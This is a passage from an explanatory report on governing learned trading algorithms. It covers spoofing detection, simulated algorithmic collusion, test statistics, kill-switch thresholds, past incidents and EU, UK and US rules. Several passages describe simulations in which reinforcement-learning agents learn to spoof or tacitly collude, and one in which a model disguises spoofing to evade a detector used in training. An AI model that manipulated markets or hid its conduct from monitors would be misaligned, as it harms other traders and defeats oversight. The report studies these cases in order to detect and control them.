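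The winning candidate bought heavily at the start and drove up the price. Traders who followed the trend kept the price rising after the candidate slowed its buying, and the candidate then sold its shares for more than it had paid. Mizuta also ran the search with fixed prices, as in an ordinary backtest, and the best candidate then tended just to buy, because the price was below the fundamental value.

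Both searches produced a profitable trader, and no one could have told from the profits alone that one of them was a manipulator. A firm can turn the comparison into a test by sending the same orders into a market that reacts to them and into one with fixed prices. An ordinary trader's market impact raises its costs, so it should earn more when prices are fixed. If the algorithm earns much less when they are fixed, a large part of its profit probably comes from moving the price. The test works best for orders that trade immediately, because a firm can't tell from a fixed record who would have traded with an order left waiting.

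Mizuta set out to show that this kind of learning is possible, and the evidence supports no more than that. The full search ran only once. All the candidates faced the same 900 traders with the same random numbers, so the winner was a schedule fitted to one sequence of events and could not respond to a different one. The market was also unusually easy to manipulate. Traders' weights on the recent trend ranged up to 100, while their weights on fundamental value went no higher than 1. With fewer trend followers, the early buying might have earned nothing.

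### Unlawful strategies and the signs of spoofing

A trading algorithm may also have learned a manipulative strategy, which is neither sound nor a technical fault. The algorithm works as trained and may earn steady profits, but the strategy is unlawful. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl warn in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* that autonomous trading systems may manipulate markets or tacitly collude even if their owners do not intend it.

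*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled spoofing as a reinforcement-learning problem. Byrd went further and tested whether an agent would discover spoofing by itself. He first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It buys shares, then places bids slightly below the best bid to make demand look stronger than it is. It keeps moving these bids so that they stay near the best price without trading. When other traders have pushed the price up, it sells its shares and cancels the bids. The fast traders that read the order book lost money to it.

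Byrd then replaced this program with a simple reinforcement-learning agent. Its reward was its trading profit, minus a small charge for every request to the exchange. The agent learned to spoof, which was the most profitable strategy. Byrd had supplied the necessary actions, including placing a bid below the market, refreshing it and cancelling it, but nothing in the reward favoured deception. Most real trading algorithms can take the same actions.

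The order of the actions matters more than their number. A purchase, three bids, a sale and three cancellations, in that sequence, look like spoofing. The same eight actions in another order may be innocent, so daily totals of orders and cancellations can't settle the matter. A monitor can look for these signs instead:

- The algorithm cancels large orders on one side soon after it trades on the other.
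- It keeps repricing large orders so that they stay close to the best price but rarely trade.
- Its position shrinks while its visible orders suggest that it wants to buy, or grows while they suggest that it wants to sell.
- Prices move after the large orders appear and move back after they vanish.

A high cancellation rate is weak evidence by itself, because legitimate market makers also cancel most of their orders. The timing of cancellations is more informative. Suppose an algorithm's large bids have a 4% chance of cancellation in an average second and a 60% chance in the second after it sells. A market maker that has just sold usually wants to buy the shares back, so it has a reason to keep its bids. Compliance staff should therefore ask for an explanation of the difference.

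The retailer algorithm needs the same check in reverse. After 10:40 it only bought, and the price fell as it bought. It could have caused the fall, and so bought more cheaply, by placing large sell orders and cancelling them before they could fill. A list of its trades would not show these orders, so the risk manager has to look at cancelled orders too. The firm can also rerun the episode in a simulator and hide the algorithm's waiting orders from the other traders. If most of the profit disappears, the profit depended on how others reacted to those orders.

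Under US law, spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order before it trades. As Byrd notes, CFTC guidance excludes reckless trading from spoofing, so spoofing that an algorithm learned inadvertently may not currently be a violation. A firm that has seen the pattern and left the algorithm running would probably find it much harder to argue that the spoofing was inadvertent.

Byrd also tried to train the agent not to spoof. He trained a neural network to estimate, from an agent's last 20 actions, the probability θ that it was spoofing. He then multiplied the reward from each profitable sale by 1 − θ, so that a $100 profit with θ = 0.9 counted as $10. In his experiments, the agent trained this way stayed profitable while avoiding spoofing that would have earned more. However, a policy may learn to spoof in ways its detector misses. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on governing AI in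 finance, describes another simulation in which a model learned to disguise spoofing as legitimate market making. A firm should therefore keep a second detector that is not used in training.

### Two routes to collusive profits

Manipulation is visible in one algorithm's orders, but collusion depends on how several algorithms respond to one another. Traders collude when they each trade less so that all of them earn more. Dou and colleagues simulated two speculators who learn an asset's value before anyone else and choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders add random orders, a large group of other investors responds to the price and ignores news, and a market maker sets the price. Each round has a new asset. If both speculators trade heavily on their information, they move the price against themselves. They earn more when both hold back, although either could gain in a single round by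 trading more.

Each speculator uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how much each order size is worth in each situation. A situation consists of the previous round's price and asset value, together with the current asset value. After each round, the speculator updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α = 0.01 is the weight on new experience, and ρ = 0.95 is the weight on future profits. The speculators can't communicate. They begin by choosing orders at random and gradually come to rely on their estimates. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each type of market. Each session continued until neither speculator's strategy had changed for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

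They measured the result with an index:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

π is the speculators' average profit, π_N is their profit under competition and π_M is their profit if they acted as a single monopolist. In a market with little noise, Δ averaged about 0.75, which put profits about 10% above the competitive level. Profits were also well above that level in a very noisy market. Anyone who looked only at the profits would probably have assumed that the same thing was happening in both.

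To find the cause, Dou and colleagues tested how the trained speculators responded to disturbances. They first moved the price by adding an unexpected order to one round. In the quiet market, an order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on the next round. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made both speculators trade more aggressively, by a similar amount each time. In the noisy market, the speculators didn't respond at all.

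Next, they forced one speculator to trade more for a single round. In both markets, that speculator gained at the other's expense. In the quiet market, both speculators then traded aggressively, which reduced their profits. In the noisy market, the other speculator carried on as before. Finally, they removed the previous price from the speculators' inputs in the quiet market, and Δ fell to zero.

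In the quiet market, the profits depended on learned punishment. The speculators traded cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one, so trading more in one round led to lower profits in the next. Each had learned only which orders earned the most after which prices, and had no concept of a rival. This mechanism works only when there is little noise and many investors ignore news, because otherwise the price carries too little information about what the other speculator did.

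The profits in the noisy market came from a learning bias that both speculators shared. Suppose an aggressive order is equally likely to earn $30 or lose $10, while a cautious order always earns $8. The aggressive order earns more on average ($10), but a learner that loses on its first one will switch to cautious orders and, if it rarely experiments, may never correct its low estimate. A learner that wins the first time will keep placing aggressive orders and soon correct its high estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and noise makes the problem worse. When both speculators learn to avoid aggressive orders, both earn more than they would under competition.

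### Replications and criticism

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues report no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is reasonable for the learning bias, which Dou and colleagues accept some researchers wouldn't call collusion. It is weaker for the punishment, which serves the same purpose as an agreement by making competition unprofitable.

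Tran and Yu partly replicated the trading result. At an ordinary level of noise, their Q-learners also earned more than competition would allow, but when the researchers forced one to trade more, the other never reacted. A learner that counted only the current round's profit traded even more cautiously. Future punishment can't deter such a learner, so Tran and Yu attribute its caution to the same learning bias. This is consistent with the original study, because Tran and Yu's basic market doesn't include the investors who ignore news. With little noise, the other learner did react to the forced trading, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

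In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) found stronger punishment among agents that used neural networks. They trained ten pairs of agents to sell 100 shares each over ten steps. Under competition, each agent sells early to get ahead of the other, which lowers the price for both. The trained agents waited longer to sell, and their costs were below the competitive level in all ten pairs. When the researchers forced one agent to open with a trade that would have paid off against a passive opponent, the other agent sold faster, and the first lost more than it had gained.

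Selling faster in a falling market may also be self-protection. To check this, Koulouris and Campajola looked for similar schedules and found some that would have earned the second agent more while hurting the first one less. Self-interest in that one episode therefore doesn't fully explain the response, though an agent that had failed to learn the best reply might behave the same way. The simulated market also had almost no random price movement, which makes another trader's actions much easier to detect than on a real exchange.

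| Simulated market | Result compared with competition | Response when one agent breaks the pattern | Does breaking it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues, little noise | Δ of about 0.75 | The other trades aggressively | Generally not |
| Dou and colleagues, much noise | Higher profits | None | Yes |
| Tran and Yu, ordinary noise | Profit index of 0.46 | None | Yes |
| Tran and Yu, little noise | Profit index of 0.28 | Weak | Yes |
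| Koulouris and Campajola, almost no noise | Lower costs in all ten pairs | The other sells faster | No |

Tran and Yu give an even clearer example of how profit can fail to reveal the mechanism behind it. They trained a small language model to set product prices against two opponents, one that copied its last price and one that kept undercutting it. When each trained model played against a copy of itself, both pairs achieved a profit index of 0.96. But when the researchers made one member of each pair cut its price, the model trained against the copying opponent ignored the cut, while the model trained against the undercutting opponent matched it in full. Only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting opponent produced a model that punished cuts in this way.

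All of these results come from simulations, and none shows that algorithms collude in live markets. A firm can run the same tests on its own algorithm, but usually only against copies of it, because it doesn't have its competitors' models. It still needs to know which mechanism is at work, because the remedies differ. Removing the previous price from the inputs ended the learned punishment in the quiet market, but wouldn't help much where speculators already ignore that price. For the learning bias, the remedy Tran and Yu report is to update the estimates for orders the learner didn't place as well as for those it did.

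### What clean tests prove

Suppose a firm runs 10,000 independent tests, each consisting of one decision in a different situation, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean result in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an algorithm that makes one decision a second would fail about seven times in a trading day of 23,400 decisions. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't establish this.

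The bound also holds only if the tests detect every failure. If the firm plants known faults and its tests detect only 80% of them, 10,000 tests count as 8,000, and the bound rises to about 3.7 in 10,000.

Independence is harder to achieve. If the 10,000 tests are small variations on 50 recorded days, and the algorithm tends to pass or fail a whole day at a time, the firm has in effect run 50 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 6% of days. Koulouris and Campajola report that punishment outweighed the gain in all 10,000 of their paired comparisons, but those came from only ten trained pairs, with almost no randomness between tests. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% in new training runs.

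A test result with no failures also applies only to situations like those tested. Suppose a price feed is frozen during one decision in a thousand, and the algorithm fails each time. It will fail 1,000 times in a million decisions. If the firm took all its test cases from days when the feeds worked, it could run 10,000 or ten million of them without seeing a failure.

The firm should therefore test dangerous situations separately. About 3,000 clean tests with frozen feeds, taken from many different days and stocks, would limit the failure rate in that situation to about 1 in 1,000. Limiting the overall failure rate to one in a million would require three million clean tests. At 50 microseconds each, these would run in two and a half minutes, but they would use every second of about 128 trading days, and neighbouring seconds are rarely independent. The firm also has to repeat the tests after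 each retraining.

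## Deciding whether to stop the algorithm

At 10:46 the risk manager does not yet have any of these results for the morning. Staff may need twenty minutes to compare feeds and versions, and a replay may take an hour. The algorithm keeps sending orders in the meantime, so waiting for the results means choosing to let it run. She has to decide using rough estimates of how likely a fault is and how much it would cost to stop a sound strategy or leave a faulty one running.

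### The stopping threshold

Let p be the probability of a fault, C the cost of stopping a sound strategy, and L the further loss if a faulty one continues. If the firm stops the algorithm, it loses C only when the strategy was sound, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If the firm lets it run, it loses L only when there is a fault, so the expected cost is pL. Stopping is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + L)

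Suppose that C is $200,000 and L is $10 million for an algorithm at a large firm. The threshold is then 200,000 / 10,200,000, or about 2%. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault given one-sided buying into a falling price was 4.8%. At that probability, the expected cost is about $478,000 if the firm leaves the algorithm running and $190,000 if the firm stops it. The firm should stop the algorithm, even though it is probably sound. Out of 21 such stops, about 20 will be unnecessary and cost $4 million in total, while the other will save $10 million.

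This calculation treats every cause other than a fault as harmless. If there is also a 1% chance that the trading is unlawful and would cost the firm another $5 million, that adds $50,000 to the expected cost of continuing.

L includes only the losses that continuing would add. The retailer algorithm's $30,000 profit is the same whether or not the firm stops the algorithm, so it doesn't enter the calculation. At a fault probability of 4.8%, the firm only has to judge whether L is more than about 20 times C, so it doesn't need a precise figure for L.

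Limits outside the model can change the decision. If they cap the further loss at $1 million, the threshold for stopping the algorithm rises to 17%, and the firm can let it run while investigating. Knight Capital had no such cap and lost about $10 million a minute, too fast for anyone to work through a calculation.

C depends on how long the stop lasts. The retailer algorithm makes an average of $2,500 a day, so a 20-minute pause costs about $130 in expected profit. Suppose the algorithm's limits let it buy another 8,000 shares at about $100, and the firm wants to allow for a 2% fall in the price. The extra shares would lose $16,000, while the 12,000 it already holds would lose money whether or not the algorithm is paused. The threshold for a pause is then 0.8%. If these 20 minutes were worth five times the usual amount, the threshold would still be just under 4%. The risk manager should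 therefore pause the algorithm as soon as she sees the pattern, and check the feeds afterwards.

### When stopping leaves an open position

A kill switch cancels orders, but the firm still holds whatever the algorithm has bought. Suppose the large firm's algorithm holds $100 million of shares and continually adjusts a hedge, an offsetting position in index futures. If it stops, traders have to take over the hedge or sell the shares by hand. Call the cost of this H, and suppose it is 0.5% of the position, or $500,000. The firm pays H whether or not there was a fault, so the condition for stopping becomes

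p > (C + H) / (C + L)

The threshold rises to 700,000 / 10,200,000, or 6.9%, so a fault probability of 4.8% no longer justifies stopping. If H were larger than L, no fault probability would justify it. A firm in that position needs a cheaper way to hedge. It could use a simple hedging program that runs separately from the model, but it has to build and test the program in advance. This might reduce H to $50,000, which would lower the threshold to 2.5%.

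Some kill switches also try to close the position, and this can fail. NexusFi, a website for retail traders, describes a December 2022 case in which a trader's algorithm reached its daily loss limit while holding 14 stock-index futures contracts. The kill switch sent a market order to sell them, but the exchange was rejecting market orders during a Federal Reserve announcement. The program waited for a confirmation that never came and then shut down, leaving the contracts unhedged. The account is informal, but any firm can test whether its own system would fail in the same way.

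### Responses short of a full stop

A compromise is not always safer or cheaper. If the large firm cut the algorithm's size to a tenth, and profit and potential loss shrank in proportion, the expected cost at a 4.8% probability of a fault would be about $219,000, more than the $190,000 cost of stopping when there is no position to hedge. A partial measure is worthwhile when it removes more of the danger than of the benefit. In the hedging example, a ban on new positions might reduce L to $1 million while the algorithm keeps adjusting its hedge. Even if the firm gave up the entire $200,000 profit, the expected cost would be $238,000, compared with $478,000 for letting the algorithm run and $690,000 for a full stop.

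| Response | What it preserves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller limits on orders and positions | Some profit, and a chance to watch the behaviour continue | The limits may also block orders that would reduce or hedge the position |
| Passive orders only, which wait in the order book | Income from the spread, with slower losses | Orders fill mostly when the price is moving against them, and hedges may not fill at all |
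| No new positions | Hedging and a gradual exit | A model with a wrong figure for its position may sell shares the firm doesn't have |
| An older model | Trading by a version with a longer record | The older model may not suit today's data, and may immediately sell a position it would never have built |
| Kill switch | Protection from any further orders, whatever the cause | Positions stay open, and orders meant to limit losses disappear with the rest |

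The choice depends partly on which fault the risk manager suspects. Restricting an algorithm to passive orders slows runaway buying but does nothing about spoofing, which works through waiting orders. Banning new positions helps against runaway buying only if the control takes its position figure from the exchange's records, not the model. Going back to an older model makes sense when trouble begins after retraining, though Knight made its losses worse by removing its latest code before testing the alternative.

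Many of the controls needed for these responses already exist. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, covers maximum order sizes, maximum intraday positions, price tolerances and cancel-on-disconnect, which withdraws a firm's waiting orders if its connection fails. FIA had earlier listed kill switches and limits on repeated executions among the controls that the trader, the broker or the exchange can apply. A firm should want at least one control outside its own systems, in case those systems have failed.

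A learned policy can also respond badly to a new restriction. If it was trained in a simulator that never rejected orders, it may keep resubmitting a rejected order. Before using a restriction in an incident, the firm should test it on a copy of the algorithm.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Large losses seem like an obvious reason to stop, but they can be poor evidence of a fault. In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds suffered losses far outside anything in their records, while the wider stock market rose on two of the three worst days. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of a similar type. Each day it gives share i the weight

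wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − R) / N

Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day, and R is the average return of all N shares. The strategy buys shares that did worse than average and sells short those that did better, in equal dollar amounts, so a rise or fall in the whole market should have little effect on it. Because funds had been borrowing more to make up for shrinking returns, Khandani and Lo also calculated the results with 8:1 leverage, so each $25 million of capital supports $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short sales.

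| August 2007 | Daily return, unleveraged | Daily return, 8:1 leverage | Leveraged result for the week if the fund closed its positions that evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | −2.63% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | −13.96% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −25.39% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | −1.72% |

The last column adds up the daily returns and ignores the cost of selling. A fund that kept its positions all week lost 1.72%, which would hardly have attracted attention. One that closed its positions on Thursday evening lost a quarter of its capital. One that halved them on Wednesday evening would have lost about 7.8%.

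Khandani and Lo think the losses probably began when at least one large fund or bank trading desk quickly sold a quantitative share portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. Closing that portfolio lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had sold short. Those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same directions. By Friday the selling had ended or new buyers had arrived, and prices moved most of the way back.

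They illustrate the mechanism with an absurd strategy of buying shares with odd identification numbers and selling short those with even ones. If several large funds did this and one closed its positions quickly, the others would lose money. Those losses would not show whether the strategy had ever been any good. Similarly, the losses in August 2007 were poor evidence that the funds' models had stopped working.

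The quant fund losses of August 2007 are the strongest case against stopping on losses alone. The simulated strategy's unleveraged loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 standard deviations by 2006 standards, enough to trigger almost any loss limit just when stopping was most expensive. The strategy would also have looked broken, because it bets against recent price moves and so tended to make larger bets the further prices moved against it. Many funds cut their positions at the same time to limit their losses, which added to those losses.

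None of this was clear on Thursday evening. The three days of losses could have come from a pattern that had disappeared for good, or from forced selling that had another week to run. Two more days like Thursday would have taken the leveraged loss to 48%. In 1998, a similar spiral of losses and forced sales had ended in the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Many funds' lenders could also force them to sell. Khandani and Lo call the decision to cut risk both prudent and disastrous, which seems fair.

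Even the explanation took years to develop. In a 2007 paper, Khandani and Lo described their account as tentative and based on indirect evidence. In a 2011 article under the same title, they used transactions data and concluded that the trouble had begun in July and continued until the end of the year. They also traced two waves of selling to particular hours, one on the morning of 1 August and the other on 6 August, the day before the simulated strategy's first large loss.

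On Tuesday evening, a fund could have run something like the simulated strategy as a test, because it needs only public prices. If that textbook strategy was also losing heavily, an error in the fund's own code was less likely, which would have lowered p. C would also have been higher than usual, because prices moved by forced selling often recover. If a fund expected to lose 20% of its capital by stopping a sound strategy and 20% by continuing with a failed one, its threshold was 50%, compared with 2% in the earlier example.

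The comparison could not have shown when the selling would end. But it might have led a fund to decide separately whether to stop the algorithm and what to do with its positions, and to block new bets without selling everything it held.

### Warnings that people override

A trading incident at Citigroup's London broker on 2 May 2022 shows what can happen to warnings. A human input error caused it, and no learned model was involved. The following account comes from the 2024 notices in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FSA's successor, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

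A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value, creating a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. A price feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

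At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft. The trader overrode all the soft ones with one click. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the orders. Another box then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

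An execution algorithm began selling the shares in small pieces, as designed. Within seconds, it generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate them. As European share prices fell, that desk phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause. A separate monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trading ended.

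The trader noticed the problem at 09:07, when a risk screen showed a short position of $800 million and growing, instead of the expected long position of about $1.1 billion. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. At that morning's average rate, Citigroup would have sold about $350 million of shares in that time. It sold $1.4 billion in total and lost $48 million.

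The FCA concluded that a single hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013. More warnings would not have helped, because people who see hundreds of warnings, most of them harmless, learn to dismiss them. One line comparing the order with the desk's usual size would have been much harder to ignore, but a firm shouldn't rely on anyone reading it when the possible loss is large.

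Staff may also defer to an opaque model because it has often been right. Suppose an algorithm has set off 20 alarms and was sound in 19 of them. A risk manager who assumes it is sound again will probably be correct. But a 5% chance of a fault is more than twice the 2% threshold, so she should still stop it. Experience will push her towards letting it run, since nearly every time she stops the algorithm, somebody will be able to show her the profit it would have made. Firms should therefore judge these decisions by what was known at the time, and give the risk manager authority to stop an algorithm without asking the people who profit from it.

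In one of its illustrative cases, FMSB warns of a trader who comes to rely on AI-generated summaries about clients without applying commercial judgement. A risk manager with five minutes to decide could rely on a written incident summary in the same way, so she should see the raw position, order rate and feed times alongside the summary.

People also make worse decisions when they have to work out the rules under pressure. The firm can estimate C, L and H for each algorithm in advance, write down the threshold and decide who acts if the usual person is away. For faults that can do serious damage within seconds, an automatic limit has to act before a person does.

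### Evidence for a restart

One person should be able to stop an algorithm on suspicion. Restarting it should require evidence about what happened and approval from a second person who has no stake in its profits. If staff have found a cause, a replay should show that it produces the unusual orders and that correcting it removes them. If they haven't, they need clean results from every check they could run, and the algorithm should restart with tighter limits than before. A later price move in the algorithm's favour is not evidence that it is safe.

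The firm also has to know exactly what it owns and which orders are still open. PostTrade 360's *FIA's best practices for automated trading risk controls* describes one source, the drop copy, which is a separate report of a participant's executions that the firm can reconcile with its own records. Before the model trades again, staff should give it the correct position and use recorded data to rebuild the running averages that the restart wiped.

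Restarting only part of a trade can be dangerous. In May 2018, according to the PRA, Citigroup's London broker was due to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares simultaneously for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and resent 2 million shares, but they didn't notice the rejected sale until after the closing auction. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring software had not shown that the two orders belonged together.

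A restarted algorithm can begin in shadow mode, where it receives live data and chooses orders but the firm doesn't send them. Twenty minutes at one decision a second would produce 1,200 decisions, though they would all come from much the same market conditions. Shadow mode would show whether a repaired feed works, but not whether the algorithm reacts to its own trades, because it isn't making any. To test that, the firm has to let it trade in small amounts and watch what happens to the price.

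Any temporary change to a limit needs an end date. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup loosened a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 5%, raising the threshold to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders in the May 2022 incident. Citigroup restored it four days later.

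Suppose the retailer algorithm has been paused since 10:46 and that by 11:06 every check for a fault is clean, which lowers the probability of a fault to about 2.3%. Keeping the algorithm off for the rest of the day would forgo about $1,900 in expected profit. If it is faulty and buys another 8,000 shares, the firm could lose $40,000 on them, allowing for a 5% fall in the price by the close. Keeping it off is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of a fault is above about 4.5%. Once compliance staff have reviewed the cancelled orders and found nothing suspicious, the firm can restart it, preferably with a limit that prevents it from buying more until it has sold some of its 12,000 shares. If the checks had found that a price feed stopped at 10:40, the probability would be about 72%, and the algorithm should stay off until staff have repaired the feed and replayed the morning's data.

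## What supervisors require when an algorithm cannot be explained

The firm may have to explain the morning's trading to its supervisor even if the retailer algorithm is trading again by the afternoon. Suppose the exchange noticed that the firm only bought for six minutes while the price fell, and the supervisor asks why. The firm can show that the algorithm stayed within its limits and that no check found a fault, but it can't say why the model stopped selling. Whether that answer is good enough depends partly on where the firm trades. The main European and American rules don't ban opaque models. They set requirements for testing, limits, monitoring and responsibility, and opacity makes several of these harder to meet.

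### The European rules

The EU's detailed requirements are in RTS 6, a regulation under MiFID II, its main law on investment services. In 2023 the AFM listed the provisions that a lack of explanations might affect.

| RTS 6 provision | What the firm must do | Why an opaque model makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2 | Give compliance staff at least a general understanding of the algorithms, and continuous contact with technical experts | The experts may not know why the model acts as it does |
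| Article 3 | Give risk and compliance staff the knowledge, skills and authority to challenge traders | It is hard to challenge a decision when nobody can give the reason for it |
| Article 5 | Use methods that ensure the algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner | Nobody wrote down the intended behaviour, and reading the model does not reveal the actual behaviour |
| Article 7 | Test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading | The test market has to react to the algorithm's orders as a real one would |
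| Article 13 | Run automated surveillance for market manipulation | An alert shows a suspicious pattern but not the reason for it |

RTS 6, which took effect in 2018, does not specifically address AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, added some guidance in February 2026 in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing is not binding, and a firm that departs from it has no formal duty to explain why, but national supervisors can use it in inspections. TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* reports that on 1 April the AFM told firms to build ESMA's expectations into their risk management.

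These rules apply even when a model doesn't place orders itself, if its forecasts influence how another program sets the price, time or size of an order. They also apply if a trader approves every order, because a computer has still chosen the details. If a model only suggests an opportunity and a person then trades by hand, ESMA does not count this as algorithmic trading.

The requirement on staff understanding is the hardest to interpret. The AFM suggested in 2023 that a general understanding includes the basics of machine learning, such as the consequences of using a neural network instead of a linear regression. In 2026 ESMA went further and concluded from the same article that trading algorithms "should be explainable", and that firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

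A rule about what compliance staff should know gives limited support for a requirement to explain a model's decisions. A compliance officer can understand that a policy learned to reduce trading costs from several hundred features without being able to explain individual orders. ESMA doesn't define an adequate explanation or name a method for producing one. Until it does, a firm is probably safer describing the model's objective, inputs, limits and tested behaviour than providing a list of feature attributions, which can mislead even when calculated correctly.

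The ban on unintended behaviour is a problem because, according to the AFM, it is difficult and perhaps impossible to know how a learned algorithm will trade before running it. A firm may therefore have to judge the algorithm entirely by its output and rely heavily on testing. The AFM suggests mapping how the algorithm behaves in all relevant circumstances and defining when that behaviour would count as disorderly or unintended. It also says that surveillance after the fact does not relieve firms of the duty to make sure beforehand that the algorithm behaves as intended. This was its reply to firms that said their surveillance systems would catch any misconduct so they could act at once.

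RTS 6 also requires firms to stress test the capacity of their systems. A firm that handled two million messages on its busiest day in the past six months, for example, must show that it could process four million. The test does not assess the quality of the model's decisions, so an algorithm that places poor orders could still pass.

The EU's AI Act adds little for now because its strict obligations apply to high-risk AI systems, and ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading. The EU reviews that list every year. AI systems that interact directly with the public may have to meet transparency requirements, but these would rarely affect an algorithm that only sends orders to an exchange. Where the Act does apply, ESMA expects firms to build its requirements into the governance arrangements they already need under RTS 6.

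### Limits that do not depend on an explanation

The firm can meet some requirements without knowing anything about the model's reasoning. RTS 6 requires pre-trade controls on price, order value, order volume and the number of messages, and a throttle that stops a strategy from executing repeatedly without a check. ESMA requires hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones. It says overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order. The Citigroup trader did not have to make this effort and dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click.

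ESMA also expects firms to compare the total of the child orders with the parent order, so that an execution program can't get stuck in a loop. Knight Capital lacked an adequate control of this kind.

Learned models make it harder to choose the limits. ESMA asks firms to consider the full range of signals that an algorithm might act on, including those from neural networks and reinforcement learning. Past orders may not cover that range. In the earlier example with two data feeds, one model's output was 3a − b, and the firm bought 100 shares for each unit. If a and b lie between −1 and 1 and always agree, no order exceeds 200 shares. If one feed fails so that a is 1 and b is −1, the output is 4 and the model orders 400 shares. A hard block at 250 shares would stop that order without blocking any order placed when the feeds agree.

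Firms are also expected to count how often each control triggers and to recalibrate it when conditions change. ESMA considers it good practice to measure market impact during the day and use the results to update the limits. This could go wrong if a firm let a learned model set the limits. FMSB is confident in current controls in large part because they sit outside the AI layer, and it acknowledges that embedding AI in them could create new or greater risks to the whole market. If the same bad price feed reached both the trading model and the model that sets its limits, the limits might be loosened just when the trading model began to malfunction.

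RTS 6 also requires the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk function to monitor it in real time. In ESMA's view, the head of the trading desk is not independent enough for the second role, and an IT department lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

### Britain and the United States

Britain took RTS 6 into its own law when it left the EU, so British firms started from the same requirements. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* advises them to consider ESMA's briefing by analogy, because the FCA set out a parallel agenda in its August 2025 review of firms' algorithmic trading controls. Deloitte says ESMA has moved from asking whether firms have controls to asking whether they can prove that the controls work. British banks also have to consider the PRA's principles for model risk management (SS1/23). FMSB points out that these principles apply whatever the technology, so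 they cover neural networks as well as older models.

In the United States, the market access rule, which the SEC enforced against Knight, requires brokers with access to an exchange to keep controls that block erroneous orders and orders above set credit or capital limits. The rule doesn't depend on how a program chose an order, so a broker can comply without explaining the model. But trading that passes these controls can still be unlawful.

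On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the main guidance on models that American banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve made the change jointly with two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators ask each bank to match its approach to its size, its complexity and the risks of its models.

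According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. It would therefore cover a neural network that forecasts share prices, but not a system of language-model agents that writes investment theses and trades on them. The exclusion is a little odd, because the language models are probably harder to validate. A bank using such a system must still comply with other laws, but it will have to decide how to test the system itself.

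The guidance is also not enforceable. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This weakens FMSB's February 2026 argument that existing frameworks, including SR 11-7, already provide a robust foundation for governing AI models. Regulators withdrew SR 11-7 two months later. Large banks will probably keep most of the practices they built around it, since they need them to avoid losses, but supervisors now have less basis for holding them to those practices. The retailer algorithm's owner is a small trading firm, not a bank, so neither the old nor the new guidance would have applied to it.

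### Should a firm have to explain its orders?

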